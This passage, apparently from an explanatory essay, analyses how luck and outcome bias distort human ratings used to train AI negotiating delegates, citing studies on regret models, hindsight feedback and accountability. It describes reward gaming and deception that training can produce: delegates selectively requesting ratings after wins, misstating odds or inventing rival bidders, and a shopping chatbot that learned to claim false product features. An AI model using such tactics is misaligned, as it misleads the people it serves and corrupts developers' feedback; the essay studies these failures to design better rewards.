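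Losing the buyer might also leave the seller worse off by, for example, $1,000 if she has already committed to buying another car. Holding firm would then be worth 0.8 × $600 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $280 on average, much less than before. The table shows how much of this a developer would notice.

| What the developer uses | Measured offer | Holding firm | Holding firm, if failure costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
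| Average surplus | $500 | $480 | $280 |
| Thumbs-up for more than $550 | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Comparisons won | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of episodes kept above $550 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Only the average surplus changes, and about 67 episodes of each strategy would now be enough for it to reveal the problem, instead of 1,130. The other measures depend on how often holding firm wins, not on how much the seller loses when it fails, so holding firm would still score better on them if failure cost $100,000.

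### A thumbs-up for any deal

The distortion reverses if sellers are satisfied with any sale. The measured offer then gets a thumbs-up every time, and holding firm gets one 80% of the time. The ratings therefore favor the measured offer, which is the right choice at the original odds. If nine buyers in ten would pay $5,600, holding firm would be the better choice, but the ratings would still favor the measured offer because holding firm would get a thumbs-up only 90% of the time.

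Copying would have the same effect more gradually. With those probabilities, if a developer kept every completed sale for the delegate to copy, each round of training would cut the odds of holding firm by a tenth. A delegate that held firm half the time at first would do so only about 26% of the time after ten rounds.

Training on such ratings wouldn't even keep the delegate making the measured offer for long. A sale with a surplus of $10 earns the same thumbs-up as one with $500, so if some buyers refuse to pay $5,500, the delegate will get more thumbs-ups by asking for less. The ratings would reward lower prices until every buyer accepted. The seller's own limit protects her somewhat, because she would presumably object to a price below it.

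Researchers have observed something similar with a reward that a program calculates. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a model that learned from examples to be selective about the deals it accepted, but became less selective during reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts. The paper attributes this to a reward that gave zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a deal worse than no deal, so the model had no incentive to tell the two apart. This is the closest published parallel to rating any deal as a success, though the study did not use human raters or test the effect of luck.

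*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) built the preference for agreement into the task. Sellers bargained over contracts with seven to ten terms, and failing to agree left them worse off than accepting the worst possible contract, so they were right to accept anything rather than run out of time. But a delegate trained only on this task would get no practice at refusing a bad offer, even though someone selling a car with other interested buyers would sometimes want it to refuse.

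### What do people compare?

So far the raters have compared amounts of money. If they compared decisions instead, luck would do no harm. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, set out formal versions of both possibilities. In the first, people add up the rewards in each episode they see and tend to prefer the larger total, which the researchers call the partial return. In the second, they consider regret:

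regret of a choice = average value of the best available choice − average value of the choice made

An episode's regret is the sum of the regret from each of its choices, and people tend to prefer the episode with less. Unlike the feeling of regret, this measure doesn't depend on what actually happened. In the car sale, the measured offer has a partial return of $500 and a regret of $0. Holding firm has a partial return of $600 if the buyer stays and $0 if the buyer leaves, but its regret is $20 either way. Raters who judged by regret would lean toward the measured offer in every comparison.

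Most work on learning from comparisons has assumed that people judge by partial return, the total reward within the segment of behaviour they are shown. Knox and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, people could prefer a foolish choice with a lucky result, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins. They asked people to compare short routes in a delivery game and found that regret, or how far the decisions fell short of the best available, predicted the answers better than partial return did.

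That is encouraging, but every move in the game had a predictable effect, so luck played no part. The two models differed for another reason. A car speeding toward a wall has lost no points yet, but most people would prefer one that has escaped a crash with a scrape. The evidence suggests that people look beyond the points scored so far, but it doesn't show that they would forgive an unlucky driver. Knox and colleagues say only that they suspect people can judge either way.

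Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, later added chance to the game. A vehicle that entered a tunnel came out of another tunnel chosen at random. Entering was a good bet when the goal was far away but a bad one when it was close. Each group of ten people answered a different question about the same pairs of routes. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved people's answers slightly closer to the regret model than asking which path they preferred, but the difference could easily be chance. Asking which path they would prefer to start with had a clearer effect in the same direction. This was surprising because the researchers had designed that question to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up.

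With ten people in each group, this is very little evidence about how people compare lucky and unlucky episodes. The rating experiments with known odds are better evidence, and the result nearly always affected the rating in them. Raters are therefore likely to judge finished sales at least partly by the money. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between the models has mattered little for chatbots so far, since most training compares single replies. It would matter more for a delegate that makes a series of choices and then waits for the buyer's answer.

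A developer can also be wrong about which model applies. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers developers who assume that people judge outcomes when they actually judge decisions. The opposite mistake would be more harmful here. If sellers compare the money but the developer assumes they are comparing decisions, an 80 to 20 win for holding firm will look like strong evidence that holding firm is wise, even though luck may have influenced the ratings.

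### Tactics that look like good luck

Training can also reward a delegate for changing which results people see. Even ratings that rise in a straight line with surplus fail if unlucky sellers don't leave one. If everyone whose sale succeeds gives a rating, but only a share x of those who lose their buyer do, the average rated surplus from holding firm is

$480 / (0.8 + 0.2x)

This exceeds $500 whenever x is below 80%. So if more than one disappointed seller in five closes the app without rating, holding firm has the better average. (If disappointed sellers are keener to rate than satisfied ones, the error makes holding firm look worse than it is.)

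A delegate could increase the error by asking for ratings after sales but not after failures. Training would reinforce this habit if it raised the average rating, even if the delegate had no plan to deceive anyone. The human agents in Brownback and Kuhn's dice experiment revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses when they had the choice. At those rates, holding firm would appear to bring in about $528.

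Choosing easy work can have a similar effect. Finding a buyer who is in a hurry helps the seller, even if some luck is involved, but avoiding difficult sales does not. Suppose 90% of people with a clean car give a thumbs-up and 50% of people with a rusty one do. A delegate that serves equal numbers of both will average 70%. If it persuades the owners of rusty cars not to try to sell, and they leave no rating, its average rises to 90% without any seller getting a better deal.

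Lying about a rival bidder is a harder case, because it may bring in more money on average. If 95% of buyers believe the lie and pay $5,600, while the rest see through it and leave, the lie is worth $570 on average. It therefore beats the honest measured offer even when the developer averages the surplus correctly. The honest offer does better only if getting caught costs the seller more than $1,400, perhaps through a lawsuit or a ban from the marketplace. A developer who relied on thumbs-up above $550 or on comparisons would favour the lie however high that cost was. A developer who averaged ratings given on the day of the sale would also favour it if the complaint came a month later.

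The buyer's loss isn't counted, because only the seller rates the delegate. The seller might lower her rating if she learned that the delegate had lied, but people also consider results when they judge whether an act was moral, so she may forgive a lie that worked.

Researchers have seen bargaining agents become less honest when trained to make money. *Used Car Salesbots?* first tested five untrained models, with another AI model grading their honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side at their own expense. When only one side knew the other's limit, the better-informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3, so they usually misled without quite lying, yet they won less than half of the surplus. Training on profit then made the agents better at bargaining but less honest, even though the reward was for financial gain and not for deception.

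When both sides trained together, sellers gained at the buyers' expense and the total surplus fell. The price in that game only divides the surplus, so the total can fall only when talks fail. The agents had apparently become aggressive enough to lose deals that would have benefited both sides. No client rated them and outcome bias played no part, so correcting ratings for luck alone would not have prevented this.

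## What makes ratings depend less on luck, and at what cost?

The most direct remedy is to ask for the rating before anyone knows the result, so that luck can't affect it. For example, a delegate could tell a seller that it plans to hold firm at $5,600, and she could rate the plan before the buyer replies. Loewenfeld's principals gave agents a much stronger reason to choose well when they set the bonus before knowing the result.

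The developer would have to set the timing, because most people look at the result if they can, as principals did in Brownback and Kuhn's dice experiment. Having the choice also seems to have made their judgment worse. When principals could choose whether to see the roll, each extra number an agent had bought reduced his punishment by only 7 cents, compared with 36 cents when they always saw it.

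The delegate shouldn't choose when it is rated. When agents could hide the result from principals, hiding a loss did not clearly reduce their punishment, perhaps because principals assumed a missing result was bad. A delegate could also learn to request early ratings only for plans that sound impressive.

The main drawback of early ratings is that they reward whatever sounds good at the time. Suppose the delegate thinks the buyer has an 80% chance of staying but tells the seller 95%. Holding firm then appears worth $570, so she approves, and nothing that happens later can lower her rating. Early ratings also take up her time. A sale may involve a dozen offers, and a seller who had to review each one would have little use for a delegate. A developer might therefore collect early ratings in only a small sample of sales.

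### Showing people the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how badly on-the-spot ratings can mislead. They simulated an online shop where a chatbot could see the full details of three products and the customer could not. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

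A larger language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. In the standard version, it chose as soon as the conversations ended. In the other version, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it chose after being shown how the purchase had turned out.

When Liang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average score fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When they trained it on hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the customers' average score was 0.18.

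They then had 200 people shop with help from another small model, Llama 3 8B, trained in one of the two ways. Everyone rated the chatbot twice. Between the two ratings, those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
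| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study is limited evidence about human feedback because an AI judge supplied all the training ratings and people only tested the finished chatbots. The hindsight judge was also told whether the product met the requirement, which is most of what the customer's score measures, whereas real shoppers often care about things that no single fact can settle.

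Revealing results improved the training here, whereas hiding them improved the ratings in the experiments on outcome bias. These findings are compatible because the results revealed different things. The television already had or lacked an 8K screen when the customer asked, and the chatbot could see which, so a disappointed customer learned that the chatbot had misled him. A seller who loses her buyer after a bet with known odds of 80% learns nothing comparable about her delegate.

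A developer could therefore show raters the facts that the delegate knew or could have checked, and withhold later results that depended on chance. If the delegate claimed that similar cars were selling for $5,300, the seller could see the listings it had found. If it mentioned a rival bidder, she could learn whether one existed. Raters could then penalize false claims without penalizing bad luck. This wouldn't help them identify a wrong estimate of the odds, because a single lost buyer could be the result of either a bad estimate or bad luck.

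Liang and colleagues' theory does allow for chance. They contrast two values that a rating might track:

foresight value = average benefit over the outcomes the customer expects

hindsight value = average benefit over the outcomes a simulator generates

A chatbot that makes the customer too optimistic can raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value, as long as the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the customer. The simulator may still be wrong about the world, but the chatbot's claims don't add to its errors.

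Averaging over simulated outcomes would also remove luck from a car sale, if raters saw the average. If they compared one simulated outcome from each strategy and preferred the larger sum, they would still choose holding firm in 80 of 100 comparisons. A developer could instead show them that holding firm brought in $600 in 80 of 100 simulated attempts and nothing in the other 20.

The ratings would then depend on how realistic the simulated buyers were. Liang and colleagues found that a smaller, less accurate simulator still gave customers an average score of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger one. The car sale is more sensitive to simulator error. If 85% of simulated buyers stayed when the true figure was 80%, holding firm would appear to be worth $510, and even a perfectly rational rater would choose it.

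### Comparing two agents side by side

Developers often ask people to compare two responses, which might make raters more careful. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias. Joint Versus Separate Evaluation* (Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman, 2016) found that, in hiring and promotion, evaluators focused more on individual performance and less on group stereotypes when they judged people together rather than one at a time.

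Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, expected that judging people side by side would reduce outcome bias, but found that it increased the bias. Participants judged someone whose fair intentions had led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions had led to a good one, or both. Those who judged both gave more weight to the results, and paid less attention to intentions when they rewarded or punished the two people and when they considered dealing with them again. In another experiment, people who recommended how to allocate funds to investment managers were also more biased when they saw the managers together.

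A likely reason is that results are easier to compare than intentions. With two sales side by side, anyone can see that $600 is more than $500, but working out which agent made the better bet takes thought. In Bohnet and colleagues' study, the information that stood out was also what evaluators ought to use, whereas the price that stands out in a comparison of finished sales may mostly reflect luck.

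In the last of five experiments by Sezer and colleagues, drawing attention to intentions before people learned the results reduced outcome bias among those who were making comparisons. A developer could similarly show raters two plans, ask which is better, and reveal the results later or not at all. This would take longer than asking about the finished sales, and it would again reward the plan that sounds better.

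Comparison may still help. Brownback and Kuhn cite a 1995 study by Blount in which results mattered less when people could compare an agent's intentions with those of others. But this might not hold for two well-meaning negotiators, because selfishness is different from poor judgment.

Francesca Gino was one of the four researchers who wrote *Overcoming the outcome bias*, and other researchers have since questioned the data in several of her other papers. Her three colleagues state on the website Many Co-Authors that she was not involved in collecting the data for any of this paper's five experiments. That removes one reason to doubt the results, though an independent replication would be more reassuring.

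### Judging the method

A seller could also tell her agent that she will judge how he bargains and ignore the price. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, where an agent answers only for the result. Process accountability protects him from blame for bad luck, but it can make him perform worse.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for method in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They all received the same training, and each was then judged on accuracy, method, or both equally.

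Half of the method score came from habits associated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of participants' written reasoning. Chang and colleagues promised the method group that bad luck would not lower their scores.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst score. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the accuracy group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the method group 0.33. The method group fell further behind as the tournament went on. Among individual forecasters, the gap between the accuracy and method groups was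 much smaller, about 0.02.

In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended method more were more accurate, so the method itself wasn't bad. Chang and colleagues suggest that people accountable for their method stick to the guidelines, while people accountable for results experiment and learn what works. Points for links and frequent updates might also encourage people to add them for their own sake. But deliberate gaming is less likely, because the forecasters didn't know exactly which habits earned points. An AI model in training could acquire such habits by trial and error, even if no one specified them.

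The tournament's forecasters answered many questions and got a clear score on each, so good and bad luck could even out. The tournament therefore doesn't support judging an agent by a single result.

Results from other studies are mixed. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no clear overall difference between holding people accountable for their results and for their method. Accountability for results worked better in complex tasks (by 0.48 standard deviations), and accountability for method worked better in simple ones (by 0.96). Results varied widely between the studies behind these averages. The review's table also appears to repeat the tournament's sample sizes for an unrelated experiment. Only one of the nine experiments involved negotiation, and it had 30 participants.

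*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports a similar pattern from three studies, in which holding people accountable for their method improved simple judgments but not complex ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no effect on accuracy or strategy. Bargaining is probably closer to the complex tasks, because the right offer depends on how several clues about the buyer fit together.

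Reviewers can also mistake a good explanation for a good decision. In the tournament, other forecasters could change their own forecasts after reading the participants' written reasons. They did so 10.6% of the time after reading the method group's reasons and 8.2% of the time after reading the accuracy group's. When they did change their forecasts, their accuracy improved about equally whichever group's reasons they had read. A reviewer who chose forecasters by how persuasive their reasons were would therefore have chosen the method group, even though its own forecasts were less accurate.

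An AI delegate writes its own transcript, so it could learn to justify its offers better without making better offers. A developer could show reviewers the offers and the facts behind them but leave out the delegate's commentary. This would make reviewers harder to sway, but they might miss the good reason for an unusual question. Reviewers should not see the result either, because even outsiders with nothing at stake punished bad luck in the dice experiment.

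The tournament's mixed group had more encouraging results. Its reasons were nearly as persuasive as the method group's (9.9%), and its members were about as accurate individually as those held accountable only for accuracy. A developer could combine a review of the method with the average surplus over many sales. Using the result of a single sale instead would make the rating depend more on luck again.

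### Explaining the odds

Baron and Hershey's experiments showed that telling raters the odds does not eliminate outcome bias. A rater may know that a bet had an 80% chance of success and still be unsure whether it was a good bet.

In *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?*, Bachmann (2018) tested whether removing that doubt would help. Alliance for Lifetime Income's *Can Financial Professionals Help Clients Learn Better* (2021) describes the experiment, in which students at the University of Zurich chose among four investments in each of four rounds. One investment was better than the others, but chance decided whether it paid a high, middling or low amount. Some students chose on their own. A financial professional recommended the best investment to the rest and explained why it was best.

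Students without advice rated their own reasoning lower after a low payoff than after a middling one. Among students who received advice, ratings of the advice and of their own reasoning barely changed with the payoff. But after a low payoff, both groups became less willing to repeat their choice, and the drop was significantly larger among those with advice.

So the explanation seems to have corrected students' judgment of the decision, but also made them more likely to abandon it after bad luck. Perhaps they had expected good advice to bring good results.

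The wording of the question therefore matters for developers. Users might give a fair answer to "Was this a sensible offer, given an 80% chance of success?" but not to "Would you use this delegate again?" A thumbs-down could be an answer to either question, and may be closer to the second. The explanation should also come from someone other than the delegate, which would otherwise be arguing for its own rating.

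General warnings about luck help less. *Persistence is futile* reports three experiments in which 1,600 people repeatedly chose between investment funds. The standard warning that past performance doesn't guarantee future results didn't help most of them, and it made people who knew little about finance choose worse. They kept chasing past performance even though they had 60 decisions in which to learn that it didn't work.

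The odds themselves have to be honest, and here results are useful. A developer can compare the probabilities that a delegate states with what its buyers do. If the true chance of keeping a buyer is 80%, a delegate that says so gets an average Brier score of

0.8 × (0.2² + 0.2²) + 0.2 × (0.8² + 0.8²) = 0.32

while one that says 95% averages about 0.37, which is worse. After roughly 110 sales, the difference would be twice the typical error due to luck. A developer could collect that much evidence without asking for any ratings.

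Another option is to hide other people's results when they contain no information about the agent's choice. When clients' ratings set agents' pay, showing clients a ranking of other clients' earnings made the ratings depend more on luck. But a car seller needs some idea of what similar cars sell for. She could be shown an average of recent sales instead of the best price on her street, which would mostly reflect a neighbour's luck, though she may hear about that price anyway.

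### Changing the scale, the sample or the reward model

A developer who can't stop people from seeing results can still change what it asks them and how it uses their answers. The arguments for the following designs are mainly arithmetic.

With a graded scale, a seller can show that losing the buyer is worse than missing an extra $100, which a thumbs-up for a good price cannot show. Suppose the seller gives 6 out of 7 for a surplus of $500, 7 for $600 and 1 for a lost sale. If eight buyers in ten would pay $5,600, holding firm averages 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, so the measured offer correctly rates higher, at 6. If nine in ten would pay it, holding firm averages 6.4 and correctly rates higher.

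However, luck still affects each rating on the scale, and the scale works only if sellers' ratings roughly track how much money they make or lose. A seller who gives a lost sale 3 instead of 1 raises the average for holding firm to 6.2, which reverses the verdict at the original odds. The scale also stops at 1, so a seller who already gives 1 for losing the buyer can't go lower when the failure costs her another $1,000. And choosing a number takes more effort than choosing thumbs up or down, so fewer people may answer.

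Averaging ratings over many deals removes ordinary luck but leaves any mistake that most raters share, so combining the deals before anyone rates them helps more. Suppose each rater sees two totals, one from a batch of sales in which the delegate held firm and one from an equal number in which it made measured offers, and always prefers the larger. The table shows how often holding firm produces the larger total.

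| Sales in each batch | Lost sale brings $0 | Lost sale costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 38% | 11% |
| 100 | 19% | under 0.1% |

When raters judge sales in batches of ten, their preference for more money leads them to the right answer, and they also react to the size of a loss. But each comparison requires ten times as many sales, and raters can tell less precisely which offer earned the money. A batch may also miss rare disasters. If one lie in a thousand led to a lawsuit, most batches of a hundred sales would contain no lawsuit, and lying would look profitable in them.

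A reward model that is given only what was known when the delegate acted gives identical attempts to hold firm the same score, whether or not the buyer stays. This removes much of the random variation from training, because training no longer rewards a decision in one attempt and penalizes the same decision in another.

Hiding the results from the reward model doesn't remove outcome bias if the raters saw them, because the model would learn the average of their biased judgments. The developer would have to hide the results from the raters too, or use ratings that are higher on average for the better choice. The delegate could still get a high score with a persuasive transcript. And if neither the raters nor the reward model learned what buyers did, a wrong estimate of the odds would go unnoticed unless the developer checked it separately.

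A developer could avoid most of these problems by training on the average surplus and ignoring ratings, but money is only part of what a principal cares about. A complaint about a purchase like the duplicate snowboard in Project Deal would be useful feedback unrelated to luck.
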